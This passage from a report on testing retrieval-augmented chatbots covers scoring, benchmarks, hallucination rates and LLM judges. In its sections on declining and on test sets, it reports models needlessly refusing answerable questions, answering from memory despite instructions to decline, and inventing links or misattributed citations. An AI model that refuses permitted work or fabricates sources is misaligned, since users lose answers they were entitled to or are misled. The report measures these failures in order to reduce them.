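The table averages the results over the three models and two question sets. The last column shows the share of questions that a policy declined even though the model had answered them correctly with supportive passages and the explicit rule.

| Policy | Answered, evidence missing | Answered, evidence misleading | Answered, evidence supportive | Correct answers lost |
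|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 6.2% | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% |
| Explicit rule | 0.3% | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0% by definition |
| Reasoning first | 0.0% | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% |
| Memory check | 0.1% | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% |
| Contradiction check | 0.2% | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% |

With the explicit rule, no model answered more than 3% of the questions on either set when the evidence was missing. When the evidence was misleading, the models answered 41.6% on average, ranging from 13.6% for Phi on HotpotQA to 74.3% for Llama on Natural Questions. Of those answers, 63% contained the planted error and about 3% were right.

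With supportive passages, the explicit rule also turned 378 answers into refusals, and 173 of those answers had been correct. The last column doesn't show this loss. Having the model reason before answering added little, since it was still reasoning about whether the context was sufficient.

### Why checking against the model's memory costs so much

The second-pass checks caught most of the misleading passages but also rejected a third to a half of the correct answers. Both checks use the model's memory as the standard, which was poor. Without passages, the models answered only 12% of the swapped questions correctly, yet their average stated confidence when they did answer was 91 out of 100. When memory and passage disagreed, the memory was therefore often wrong.

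Setiawan tested this explanation with Llama on Natural Questions by giving the contradiction check the right answer instead of the model's guess. With supportive passages, the share of correct answers lost fell from 30.5% to 1.1%, and the check caught misleading passages about as well as before. With degraded passages, the check still lost 58.3% of correct answers, possibly because the checking model mistook passages on related topics for contradictions.

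No company can supply the right answer in advance, and a model's memory is even less useful for a firm's private rules than for trivia. If the model declines to guess the firm's carry-over limit, the memory check has no effect. On HotpotQA, for example, Phi had no answer from memory to 95% of the questions, and the check barely changed the results. If the model does guess, it will probably guess a typical limit, and the check will reject a correct policy for being unusual. Checking against an independent record, such as the limit stored in the payroll system, is more promising. Setiawan suggests comparing the passages with one another or running a second, independent search, but tested neither.

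These three models are small and compressed, and about 13% of the swaps in a checked sample produced nonsense, such as a brewery as a party to a war. Larger models have the same weakness to some degree, as Claude Sonnet 4's results in RAGSTRESS showed. Telling the model to distrust its sources isn't enough either. In *When Context Misleads* (2026), Qwen2.5 14B answered 91.5% of one set of questions correctly from memory, but 42.0% when given misleading passages and a prompt to treat the context with scepticism.

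### Missing documents and recent models

GRAB-RAG probably overstates how reliable the gap rule is. Its questions were short, and its models had to fill in a field marked "answer" or "abstain", so they were explicitly given the option to decline every time. On China Mobile's longer prompts, every model failed to decline in most cases that had no answer.

*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on a wiki about the video game Minecraft. The search index held the wiki's pages as of 31 March 2025, and 300 of the 1,000 questions were about things the wiki first covered after that date. Without retrieval, the models correctly acknowledged that they lacked the answer 17.1% of the time on average. A single search raised this rate to 56.4%. Letting the models request up to two more searches lowered it to 46.4%, and raised accuracy on the answerable questions only from 68.5%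 to 69.3%. A firm that adopts repeated search should therefore also test it on questions its documents can't answer. Neither larger nor newer models were reliably better at acknowledging gaps.

In some failures, the model denied that something existed instead of inventing details about it. Asked about copper horse armour, which was too new for the index, Qwen3 32B replied that the item wasn't recognised and so gave no protection. Thakur and colleagues don't count this as declining, because the model couldn't know whether the item existed. The leave chatbot's original gap rule can lead to the same error. A safer reply is "I couldn't find this in the documents I searched."

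Making a system more cautious tends to make it decline answerable questions as well as unanswerable ones. After fine-tuning to decline, one small model acknowledged 89.3% of the Minecraft gaps, up from 35.7%, but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. *MARO* (2026) tested a strict refusal instruction on Korean policy reports. The system declined all ten unanswerable questions, but also 18 or 19 of the 90 answerable ones. In about half of those 18 or 19 cases, the search had returned at least one of the right passages. Emphasizing "I don't know" in Meta's wording test had a similar effect.

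### RefusalBench: six kinds of flawed evidence

Real evidence can be inadequate in ways other than lacking the answer. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) took answerable questions and damaged the question or its passages using 176 written procedures of six types.

| Type of flaw | What it could look like for the leave chatbot |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity | The question is about "the new scheme", and the passages describe two new schemes |
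| Contradiction | One passage gives a limit of five days and another eight, with no dates |
| Missing information | The passage on carrying over leave omits the number of days |
| False premise | The question is about a "leave bank", and the passages state that there is none |
| Wrong level of detail | The question asks for the company-wide average, and the passages cover two employees |
| Opinion or prediction | The question asks whether the policy is fair |

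Each of the six types comes in three intensities. A competent model should answer despite the flaw at low intensity but decline at medium and high intensity. Four models wrote the damaged versions, and the researchers kept only those that all four approved, leaving 1,600 cases with a single source passage and 1,506 with ten. None of the types is a single uncontradicted false statement, so a good score would not show that a model can avoid being misled by the kind of passage in GRAB-RAG.

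The test covered more than 30 model variants, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1, Amazon's Nova models and several families of open models. Each model had to either answer or return a code giving its reason for declining. A refusal counted as correct only if the reason was right.

Claude Sonnet 4 did best with one passage, at 73.0%, but fell to 36.1% with ten. DeepSeek-R1 had the best score with ten passages, at 47.4%. Part of the shortfall comes from models giving the wrong reason for declining rather than giving dangerous answers, since they tended to use "missing information" as a catch-all. The wrong reason can still mislead. If an employee asks an ambiguous question and is told that information is missing, they would go looking for a document the system already has instead of clarifying the question.

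Some models also refused too often, while others answered too often. With one passage, GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have declined but declined 62.8% of those it should have answered. For o4-mini, the figures were 21.5% and 17.8%. The answerable cases all contained a mild flaw, so ordinary questions would probably produce fewer needless refusals. But *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) also found needless refusals when models had sufficient information. Claude Sonnet 4, which was the best at refusing with a single passage in RefusalBench, had the highest rate, at 25.9%.

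Longer reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal accuracy by less than a point. Training made more difference. Among the OLMo 2 open models, versions trained on preferences between answers refused more accurately at every size than those trained only on example answers. Muhamed and colleagues conclude that declining well is a separate skill from answering well, and one that a firm can train or select for. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are out of date.

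### Three commercial systems and 18 gaps

In August 2026, *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) compared the document-search products of OpenAI, Google and CustomGPT.ai. All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, which they disclose. They have released their logs, and their company's product did not come first on their main score.

The researchers took 1,000 short factual questions from a public set, collected one web document for each and loaded the same documents into all three products. A check showed that 18 of the documents didn't contain the answer. These gaps were accidental, but the researchers kept them to test whether each product would decline to answer. Each product answered every question three times, and three LLM judges graded the answers with the product names hidden.

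| Product and model | Correct when it answered | Declined, all questions | Answered despite a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.4 | 98.0% | 3.3% | 22.2% |
| Google, Gemini 3 Flash | 97.0% | 0.2% | 98.1% |
| CustomGPT.ai, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5% | 11.1% | 16.7% |

The three products were nearly equal in accuracy when they attempted an answer, but Google's answered almost every gap question, even though it was instructed to decline when the documents lacked the answer. OpenAI's product had the same instructions. CustomGPT.ai's had none because the platform had no place for them, which the researchers noticed only afterwards. OpenAI's and CustomGPT.ai's results on the gap questions differed by one question out of 18, which could easily be chance.

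Of Google's 53 answers to gap questions, 33 were factually correct. The model had presumably learned them in training. Answering from training works for public trivia, but the researchers (do Rosario and colleagues) expect it to produce invented answers about private documents. They didn't test this.

CustomGPT.ai declined to answer 289 questions whose answers were in the corpus, nearly 10% of those it should have answered. In 258 of those cases the search had returned no citations, so the remedy is better retrieval. Prompting the model to decline less often would only have led it to guess.

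### A score that charges for both mistakes

Ordinary accuracy gives one point for a correct answer and none for anything else, so a guess never scores worse than a refusal. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that such tests encourage models to guess, and propose subtracting points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses *k* points and a refusal scores zero, a system that is right with probability *p* earns an average of *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) points by answering, which is above zero when *p* is above *k*/(*k* + 1). With *k* = 4, the penalty that Do Rosario and colleagues chose, the system gains by answering only when it is more than 80% likely to be right.

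This score treats a needless refusal the same as a justified one. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, add a charge for declining an answerable question, because the user then has to ask someone else. With *r* as that charge, a system's total is

score = correct answers − *k* × wrong answers − *r* × needless refusals.

On a question that the corpus can answer, answering now scores *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average and declining scores −*r*. Answering is better when

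*p* > (*k* − *r*)/(1 + *k*).

A higher charge for wrong answers raises the confidence that the system needs, and a higher charge for refusals lowers it. Lei and colleagues also give a point for each justified refusal. Setting that to zero keeps the totals comparable with those of Do Rosario and colleagues, whose published figures imply roughly these counts over 3,000 attempts per product:

| Product | Correct | Wrong or unsupported | Needless refusals |
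|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2,838 | 63 | 57 |
| Google | 2,871 | 123 | 4 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 2,589 | 73 | 289 |

Any answer to a gap question counts as unsupported here, even if it happens to be true.

In this first comparison, a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *k* points, and a refusal scores zero. At *k* = 4, Google scores 2,871 − 4 × 123 = 2,379 and CustomGPT.ai scores 2,589 − 4 × 73 = 2,297. At *k* = 9, CustomGPT.ai leads by 1,932 to 1,764. Google has 282 more correct answers and 50 more wrong ones, so the two systems tie when *k* is 282/50, or about 5.6.

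Deducting one point for each needless refusal moves the crossover to about *k* = 11.3, because Google also has 285 fewer needless refusals. Google then leads again at *k* = 9, by 1,760 to 1,643. An evaluation that penalises only wrong answers can therefore favour a cautious product that users would find less useful. The gap between the two products at *k* = 4 is small enough to be chance. OpenAI beats CustomGPT.ai whatever the penalties, since it is better in all three columns.

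### Setting the penalty for a help desk and for drug dosing

The penalties should reflect the consequences of each mistake relative to the value of a correct answer. An IT help desk can measure these in minutes. Suppose a correct answer saves a ten-minute call, a wrong one wastes fifteen minutes on the wrong fix, and a needless refusal wastes two minutes before the user calls anyway. Dividing the wasted minutes by the ten saved gives *k* = 1.5 and *r* = 0.2, so the system should answer whenever it is more than 52% likely to be right.

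Few people could put a number of minutes on a wrong dose. Medical statisticians have a way round this, which *Extensions to decision curve analysis* explains with prostate biopsies. A man who would accept a biopsy at a cancer risk of 20% or more, but not below, is in effect treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A hospital can likewise ask its pharmacists how reliable an answer would have to be before a nurse should receive it instead of looking up the dose. If the threshold is *t*, the penalty is

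*k* = (*t* + *r*)/(1 − *t*).

With a threshold of 99%, and a deduction of 1 for each refusal because looking up the dose delays treatment, the penalty *k* is 199. At 95%, it would be 39. Because small changes in the threshold change *k* so much at this end of the scale, it is worth asking several pharmacists for a threshold and checking whether the choice of system stays the same across their answers.

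Applying both sets of charges to the trivia results illustrates the effect, although none of the questions concerned computers or doses in a hospital:

| Product | Help desk (*k* = 1.5, *r* = 0.2) | Drug dosing (*k* = 199, *r* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2,732 | −9,756 |
| Google | 2,686 | −21,610 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 2,422 | −12,227 |
| Declining every question | −589 | −2,946 |

For the help desk, all three products are far better than having no system, and Google's tendency to answer rather than decline does little harm. For dosing, Google drops to last place, but the ranking hardly matters because a system that declined every question would be better than any of the three. They were right on 97 to 98% of the questions they attempted, and the pharmacists wanted 99%. The hospital would need a more selective system, or one that shows the nurse the official dosing page without writing an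 answer.

One system may need different penalties for different questions. A help desk also receives questions about deleting files or disabling security software, where a wrong answer does far more harm than wasting fifteen minutes. Lei and colleagues prompted models to assess the risk of each question before answering, but this beat a plain hint about refusing in only one of four models. The firm should therefore sort topics into a few risk levels itself.

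A model that answers fewer questions correctly can still be the better choice if it declines more reliably when it should. On Lei and colleagues' 15,000 questions, half of which called for a refusal, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75.0% of the answerable ones correctly and Gemini 3.6 Flash only 61.7%. But Gemini declined 91.9% of the questions it should have declined, compared with 62.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and had the higher overall score. Extended reasoning, tested on four models, made all of them better at answering and worse at declining. The refusal penalty doesn't need to be exact, because the ranking of the 20 models barely changed for penalties between 0.5 and 4 and changed substantially only from 16 upwards.

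### From a threshold to a working rule

Putting "answer only if you are 99% sure" in the prompt probably won't enforce that threshold. When Muhamed and colleagues had models rate their confidence, at least 73% of responses had the highest rating, and only 40 to 69% of those were correct. The ratings can still help rank answers. In Lei and colleagues' tests, ranking responses by stated confidence improved all five models' scores compared with using only the decision to answer or decline.

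A firm can therefore run test questions through the finished system, rank the answers by stated confidence and find the cut-off above which enough of them are correct. About a hundred questions would give the help desk a usable estimate. A firm that requires 99% accuracy would need about 300 answers above the cut-off, all correct, to be reasonably confident that the true error rate is below 1%.

The test questions need to include some with misleading passages, because those can raise a model's confidence along with its error rate. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) found inflated confidence in GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 even when only part of the context was false. A cut-off that works well when evidence is missing may still let a mistyped dose through. To catch such errors, the hospital needs a check that depends on neither the passage nor the model,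 such as a program that compares every dose in an answer with the limits in the pharmacy's database.

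## Testing the whole system and finding the part at fault

A wrong answer rarely shows which part of the system caused it. In *RAGTrace*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 language-model researchers and experts from other fields, who had trouble telling whether the search had missed the right information or the generator had misread it.

Correct answers can hide faults too. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2026), in *From Logs to Faults*, ran 300 questions through each of five open-source systems. At least one stage went wrong in 551 of the 1,500 runs, yet 202 of those runs still ended in a correct answer. For example, a generator can explain what "GDPR" stands for from its training, even if the search misses the definition. The same fault would matter for a question about the company's own procedures, which its training didn't cover.

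### Building a test set from real questions

A language model can write thousands of test questions from a firm's documents at almost no cost, but they may not resemble what people ask. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026) compared two sets of questions for an administrative chatbot at Warsaw University of Technology: 1,851 generated this way and 322 that students had recently needed answered.

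| | Written by a model | From students |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 15.7 words | 6.8 words |
| Source pages needed | 165 | 53 |
| Questions with no single source page | 0% | 49% |
| Right page in the top five results | 82–90% | 53–55% |

A typical student question was "Session end date?" A quarter of the student questions that had a source page needed the academic calendar page. A program that ignored the question and always returned the five most requested pages would have scored 54.5%, the same as the best of the three retrievers tested.

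The model-written questions also favoured a slower system, hybrid search, which scored 89.6% on them against 84.9% for embedding search in the same database. On the student questions, hybrid search scored 52.7% and embedding search 54.5%, a difference of three questions. Kucia and Gawlik describe this as a reversed ranking, though a tie is the safer reading. Hybrid search took 2.7 seconds per query on the student questions, compared with 1.6 for embedding search. The students wrote their questions in a survey, which may have made the questions shorter than ones they would type into a chatbot.

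Before launch, a firm can take real questions from support tickets, emails and the logs of its existing search tool. Kucia and Gawlik suggest collecting 50 to 100. A pilot yields more questions. In *EvidenT*, Kabra, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave 55 Bloomberg staff an assistant for a month and turned some of their roughly 4,000 queries into a test set of about 500. The pilot also showed the assistant inventing links and citing real documents that didn't contain the cited claim.

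Real questions may include few of the rare cases that do the most harm, so someone has to add those by hand. For the leave chatbot, they might look like this:

| Kind of question | Example | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | "Can I give unused leave to a colleague?" | Reply that the search found nothing on this |
| False premise | "How do I claim the January payout for unused leave?" | Point out that the policy provides no payout |
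| Old version | "What was the carry-over limit in 2022?" | "Eight days", citing the 2021 handbook |
| Confused versions | "Does the 2021 form still work?" | Name the form that replaced it |

*Development of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation Virtual Assistant for Enhanced Information Discovery* (2026) describes a similar test of an astronomy assistant. The test questions include one about a table column that doesn't exist and one about whether tutorials for an old data release work with a newer one.

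New staff, managers and the personnel department should all contribute questions, because they use different words and may have access to different documents. Each question needs an expected answer or behaviour, the passages that support it, and the type of account it is asked from. The firm should keep some questions for a final test, because a team that repeatedly checks its changes against the same questions will eventually fit the system to them.

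*Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (2026) describes how to use a firm's existing index to automatically generate test questions that need several documents to answer, but cautions that these questions may favour retrievers similar to the one that selected the documents. The test should run on the firm's own files, because in the 72,000 test runs of *RAG-TESTER* (2026), real PDFs exposed far more failures than generated documents did.

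### The same question in different words

People may ask for the same fact in different ways. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (Perçin, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this matters in 12 pipelines, combining four retrievers with three generators of 7 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o rewrote each question to make it more formal, make it vaguer or add background, and a program added typing errors. Each type of change produced five versions of every question.

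The table gives recall@5, in per cent, for two of the retrievers, BM25 and the embedding model BGE. Natural Questions is the set of general questions described earlier, and BioASQ is the biomedical one.

| Wording | Natural Questions: BGE | Natural Questions: BM25 | BioASQ: BGE | BioASQ: BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.6 | 35.9 | 36.1 | 45.2 |
| More formal | 61.7 | 32.8 | 34.8 | 37.9 |
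| Padded | 55.1 | 23.6 | 33.0 | 25.0 |
| Vaguer | 51.6 | 23.6 | 30.2 | 33.4 |
| Typos in 10% of words | 50.0 | 25.9 | 30.4 | 35.9 |
| Typos in 25% of words | 34.4 | 17.1 | 27.8 | 29.9 |

Padding hurt keyword search most, probably because every extra word raises the score of some irrelevant passage. On BioASQ it reversed the ranking of the two retrievers. Typos hurt BM25 proportionally more than BGE on both of these question sets, although Perçin and colleagues conclude that keyword search copes better with them.

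To separate the generator's errors from the retriever's, they also ran the questions closed-book and with only the correct passages. Typos badly hurt closed-book answers, but the generators mostly recovered when given the right passages. On Natural Questions, answer quality rose and fell with retrieval quality. On BioASQ with embedding search, padding the questions or making them vague barely changed recall but clearly harmed the answers, which suggests the generator was at fault.

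These models were small, and their pipelines had no reranker and no step to rewrite the question, so current systems may be less sensitive to how a question is worded. A firm can check its own system by writing short, rambling, misspelled and vague versions of a few dozen test questions. The best response to a vague version may be to ask for clarification.

### Errors per claim and errors per answer

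A long answer can be nearly all correct and still contain an error, so hallucination has two error rates. The claim-level rate is the share of all claims that are hallucinated, where a claim is the smallest statement that someone could check separately. The answer-level rate is the share of answers that contain at least one hallucinated claim.

The benchmark ClaimRAG-LAW, from *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026), measures both. GPT-4 wrote the questions and reference answers, and a legal expert reviewed them. Of the 317 questions, 149 are in English about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and 168 are in French about Luxembourg's civil code. Software splits each of the tested system's answers into claims and counts a claim as hallucinated if neither the reference answer nor any retrieved passage supports it, so a correct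 claim from the generator's memory doesn't count as hallucinated.

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) analysed eight systems in August 2026. Each paired a retriever, either BM25 or the embedding model E5, with one of four generators, and supplied ten passages per question.

| System | GDPR: claims per answer | GDPR: claims hallucinated | GDPR: answers affected | Civil code: claims per answer | Civil code: claims hallucinated | Civil code: answers affected |
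|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6 | 4.6% | 29.5% | 6.1 | 17.9% | 45.8% |
| BM25, Mixtral 8x7B | 10.1 | 3.4% | 20.1% | 6.4 | 16.4% | 41.1% |
| BM25, GPT-4o | 13.5 | 2.9% | 30.9% | 6.9 | 4.1% | 15.5% |
| BM25, GPT-5 | 17.9 | 1.5% | 20.1% | 7.5 | 1.2% | 8.3% |
| E5, Llama 3.1 8B | 9.2 | 9.5% | 48.3% | 5.7 | 11.2% | 32.1% |
| E5, Mixtral 8x7B | 6.0 | 4.7% | 21.5% | 4.0 | 4.7% | 13.7% |
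| E5, GPT-4o | 6.9 | 3.0% | 20.1% | 4.3 | 3.3% | 9.5% |
| E5, GPT-5 | 9.5 | 5.6% | 36.2% | 6.2 | 4.9% | 22.0% |

On the GDPR, BM25 with GPT-5 hallucinated 1.5% of its claims, but 20.1% of its answers contained at least one hallucination. The length of the answers explains most of the difference. If errors are independent, an answer with 17.9 claims has a probability of 0.985^17.9, or about 76%, of containing no hallucinations, so about 24% of answers would contain at least one.

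Fewer answers contain hallucinated claims than independent errors would produce, because the errors cluster. Of this system's 149 answers, 119 had no hallucinated claims, 15 had one, and 15 had between two and five. In total, 30 answers (about 20%) contained 51 hallucinated claims. Pooling all the claims gives a rate of about 1.9%, slightly above the published 1.5%, which averages each answer's own percentage. If errors were independent at 1.9%, about 29% of answers would be affected.

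The claim-level hallucination rate makes systems that write a lot look better than they are. On the GDPR, E5 with Mixtral hallucinated three times as large a share of its claims as BM25 with GPT-5, but nearly the same share of its answers, because it wrote a third as many claims. The answer-level rate is more useful for a user who will act on the whole answer. But short, incomplete answers can score well on it, so a firm should also measure how much of the reference answer each reply covers.

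### Retriever, question type and user type

The generator made a large difference in the legal tests. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest share of answers with a hallucination when paired with E5 on both laws and with BM25 on the civil code. The retriever's effect depended on the generator. On the GDPR, replacing BM25 with E5 cut the number of GPT-4o's answers with a hallucination from 46 to 30 out of 149. Keeping BM25 and replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 also cut it to 30, but making both changes raised it to 54. The pattern was the same on the civil code, where 26 of 168 answers had a hallucination at first, 16 or 14 after one change, and 37 after both.

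Differences in retrieval, which was scored separately, may explain this. On the GDPR, E5's passages supported about 65% of the claims in the reference answers, while BM25's supported 82 to 86%. With E5, GPT-4o wrote about half as many claims. Its claim-level rate stayed at about 3%, so it had fewer affected answers mainly because it wrote less. It also covered less of the reference answer (63% instead of 78%). GPT-5 seems to have filled the gaps from memory. With E5, 8.6% of its claims were correct but missing from the passages, compared with 1.6% with BM25, and it also hallucinated more.

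The ranking of systems didn't fully carry over to other questions. Das and colleagues repeated the test with six of the systems on 142 questions written by a legal expert, half on each law. On the civil code, the answer-level rate for BM25 with GPT-5 rose from 8.3%, the best of the original eight, to 33.8%. E5 with GPT-4o did best on both laws, at 4.2% and 8.5%. Das and colleagues conclude that the main trends held. That is broadly true of Llama's high rates, but the best system changed.

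Results for some question types rest on very few cases. Of the 317 benchmark questions, 268 are general legal research, 33 ask for a specific fact, 13 contain a false premise and only three depend on the date or jurisdiction. BM25 with GPT-5 made no errors on the five false-premise questions about the civil code, but a system with a true error rate of 45% would do the same about 5% of the time. On the expert's false-premise questions about the civil code, the same BM25 and GPT-5 system hallucinated in 32.3% of its answers.

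Questions with false premises seem to be harder in some settings. The expert's GDPR questions include 26 of them, and all six systems had their highest rate on this type, from 11.5% to 53.9%. On the civil code, only two of the six did.

Das and colleagues also labelled each question as typical of a legal expert, a civil officer or a citizen. They report that the experts' questions generally led to fewer hallucinations, but compared with the citizens' questions, this was true in only 4 of the 16 combinations of system and law. In one of those four, BM25 with Llama on the civil code, the hallucination rate was 26.2% for experts' questions and 80.0% for citizens'. With GPT-5 in place of Llama, the rate was higher for experts' questions, at 11.7% compared with 2.9% for citizens'. GPT-4 wrote the questions, so they may differ from what real citizens ask. A firm that wants to know whether new staff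 get worse answers would need to collect questions from them.

### Finding the part at fault

Five tests, run in this order on the same questions, narrow down the cause. Each changes one thing and then puts it back.

1. **Remove the passages.** Relax any rule that restricts the generator to its sources, and have it answer closed-book. If the score barely falls, either the search adds little or the questions test general knowledge. Questions that the generator gets right only without passages suggest that the passages mislead it.
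2. **Supply the correct passage.** Do this once with the correct passage alone and once with it added to the usual ones. Any failure that disappears came from the search or from a step between the search and the generator. Any failure that remains comes from the generator, the prompt or a mistake in the reference answer.
3. **Swap the retriever.** Use an off-the-shelf hybrid search and keep the number of passages the same. In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), supplying more passages kept raising the retrieval scores, while the quality of the answers peaked and then fell.
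4. **Swap the generator.** Use a strong general-purpose model with the original retriever and prompt.
5. **Restore a plain prompt.** Keep only short rules on using the sources and declining.

The first two tests need no new components, and their results show the most that the others could achieve. If supplying the right passage fixes only three failures in a hundred questions, for example, a new retriever isn't worth much effort. The search is often worth checking early, though. In the runs that Naveed and colleagues analysed, 71% of the 357 wrong answers involved a fault in some stage before the generator.

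Many runs had more than one fault, with 670 faults across 551 runs. *RAGExplorer* (2026) automates a similar sequence of checks but assigns each wrong answer a single main cause, which can hide a second one. One bad document can also cause ten failures. *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (2026) groups failed questions whose retrieved passages overlap by more than 0.8. Overlap is the number of passages that two questions' lists share, divided by the number of distinct passages across both lists. With five passages per question, only identical sets exceed 0.8, because two lists that share four passages contain six distinct ones, an overlap of 0.67. A firm that retrieves five should use a lower cut-off.

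### A worked example with 100 questions

Suppose the personnel department's chatbot has a fine-tuned retriever and a prompt that has grown to twelve rules. The department tests it on 100 questions. The documents contain answers to 80 of them, and the other 20 are gaps. The chatbot gets 52 of the 80 right and 12 wrong, and declines 16. It also answers 4 of the gap questions, which makes 16 wrong answers in all.

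Without passages, the generator answers only 6 of the 80 questions correctly, so it needs the documents for most of them. It gets 66 right when the correct passage is added to the usual ones, and 70 when it is given the correct passage alone. If these changes made no right answer wrong, then of the 28 failures with the usual passages, 14 came from missing evidence, 4 from distracting passages, and the other 10 from the generator, the prompt or the reference answers.

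The team then changes one part at a time. The score drops 1.5 points for a wrong answer and 0.2 for a needless refusal, the same help-desk penalties used in the section on declining to answer.

| System | Correct | Needless refusals | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 52 | 16 | 16 | 24.8 |
| Hybrid retriever | 61 | 9 | 14 | 38.2 |
| General-purpose generator | 54 | 15 | 16 | 27.0 |
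| Plain prompt | 60 | 8 | 16 | 34.4 |
| Hybrid retriever and plain prompt | 50 | 4 | 32 | 1.2 |
| The same, plus a rule on dates | 68 | 5 | 11 | 50.5 |

The new retriever adds nine correct answers and the plain prompt adds eight, so a team that tested them only separately would expect about 69 from the two together, but the combination gets 50. In the logs, the new retriever's hybrid search often returns the current policy and the 2021 handbook together, and the plain prompt lacks the long prompt's rule to follow the document in force. Dropping the rule had seemed harmless because the old retriever rarely returned the handbook. Restoring the rule brings the total to 68.

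The team should also check whether the gains could be due to chance. The new retriever corrected 13 answers and spoiled 4. If the two retrievers were equally good, each of those 17 changes would be as likely to be a correction as an error, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 5% of the time. The plain prompt corrected 14 answers and spoiled 6. If the two prompts were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 12% of the time.

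The team should install the hybrid retriever now and keep the long prompt. The plain prompt with the date rule looks even better, but the team found it by studying these 100 questions, so they should switch to it only if it also beats the long prompt on the questions they set aside. The new generator isn't worth its cost.

With two options for each of three parts, testing every combination takes only eight runs. *RMIT-ADM+S at the SIGIR 2025 LiveRAG Challenge* (2025) tested a similar grid of combinations and used analysis of variance, a statistical method for separating the effects of several changes.

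### How far to trust an LLM judge

The worked example needs more than 800 graded answers. Most of the firms interviewed in 2025 graded by hand, which is hard to keep up at that scale, so the alternative is an LLM judge. The usual measure of whether a judge agrees with experts is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of answers on which the two graders agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. The correction matters when most answers are right. If 95% are right, a judge that approves everything agrees with the expert 95% of the time, but its kappa is zero. Kappa can also come out misleadingly low on such lopsided data, and *LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a study of legal retrieval, recommends a related statistic, Gwet's AC2, for that case.

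In medicine, how well LLM judges agree with experts depends on the task. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and found moderate to strong agreement in many of those that checked it. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 on structured tasks such as extracting facts from records, but only 0.47 to 0.71 on diagnosis and safety. Doctors agreed with one another about as little on diagnosis and safety, so a better judge might not score higher.

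*PRBench* (2025) found much the same on 101 professional tasks. GPT-4.1 agreed with experts about as well as two experts agreed with each other (kappa of 0.61 and 0.59). The graders checked answers against specific criteria, which is easier than judging them unaided. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), LLM judges assessed explanations of human-rights rulings. At best they reached only fair agreement with a legal expert, and even that is uncertain because the sample was 30 documents.

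An LLM judge can agree with people most of the time and still give a misleading score. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which tested questions about statutes, an LLM judge agreed with human graders on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. Kappa was about 0.74, compared with 0.88 between the two human graders. The judge rejected an answer that people accepted in 10.8% of all cases, often because the answer was correct but not specific enough. It accepted an answer that people rejected in only 0.9%. As a result, the judge marked 62% of the answers correct, while people marked 72% correct.

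A firm can correct for a bias like this if experts have graded a sample. Let *a* be the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and *b* the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If the judge accepts a share *j* of a new system's answers, the estimated share that are truly correct is

(*j* + *b* − 1)/(*a* + *b* − 1).

In the statute test, *a* is 0.85 and *b* is 0.97. If that judge accepted 70% of another system's answers, the estimate would be about 82%. The correction assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on both systems. This may not be true if one system writes much shorter answers than the other.

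Rare and serious errors are the hardest for an automated judge to find. Das and colleagues compared their claim checker, which ran on a 2023 version of GPT-4, with a legal expert's labels. The expert found seven GDPR claims that contradicted the source, of which the checker caught one, while raising about 37 false alarms. In the civil code claims, it caught 8 of 24 contradictions. It also failed to recognise support for 27% of the GDPR claims that the expert considered supported. Errors of that size make a hallucination rate of 1.5% very approximate, and small gaps between the eight legal systems mean little.

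A firm can't tell from the published figures how well a judge will grade answers about its own documents. It should have two of its experts grade the same hundred or so answers, including plenty of wrong ones, then compare the judge's grades with each expert's and the experts' grades with each other. It should hide from the judge which system wrote each answer. People should still read every answer on subjects where one mistake could hurt someone.

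### When to test again and what to log

Any change to a part can alter how the others behave, so the full set has to run again.

| Change | Before the test | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the generator | Keep the old version available for comparison | Changes in answer length, refusals and use of memory |
| New embedding model | Recompute every vector, and reset any cut-off that depends on similarity scores | Losses on one type of document or one group of users |
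| New prompt | Record which rules changed | Failures on questions that the old rules covered |
| New or withdrawn documents | Update the reference answers and the list of gaps | Old versions that still appear, and right passages that have dropped in rank |

Document changes are easy to overlook. If the carry-over limit rises from five days to six, a test with the old reference answer will mark a correct answer wrong. A vendor may also update a hosted model without much notice, so a small set of fixed questions should be run every day or week. Each new version of the judge should be compared with the experts again, or a change in the judge could look like a change in the system.

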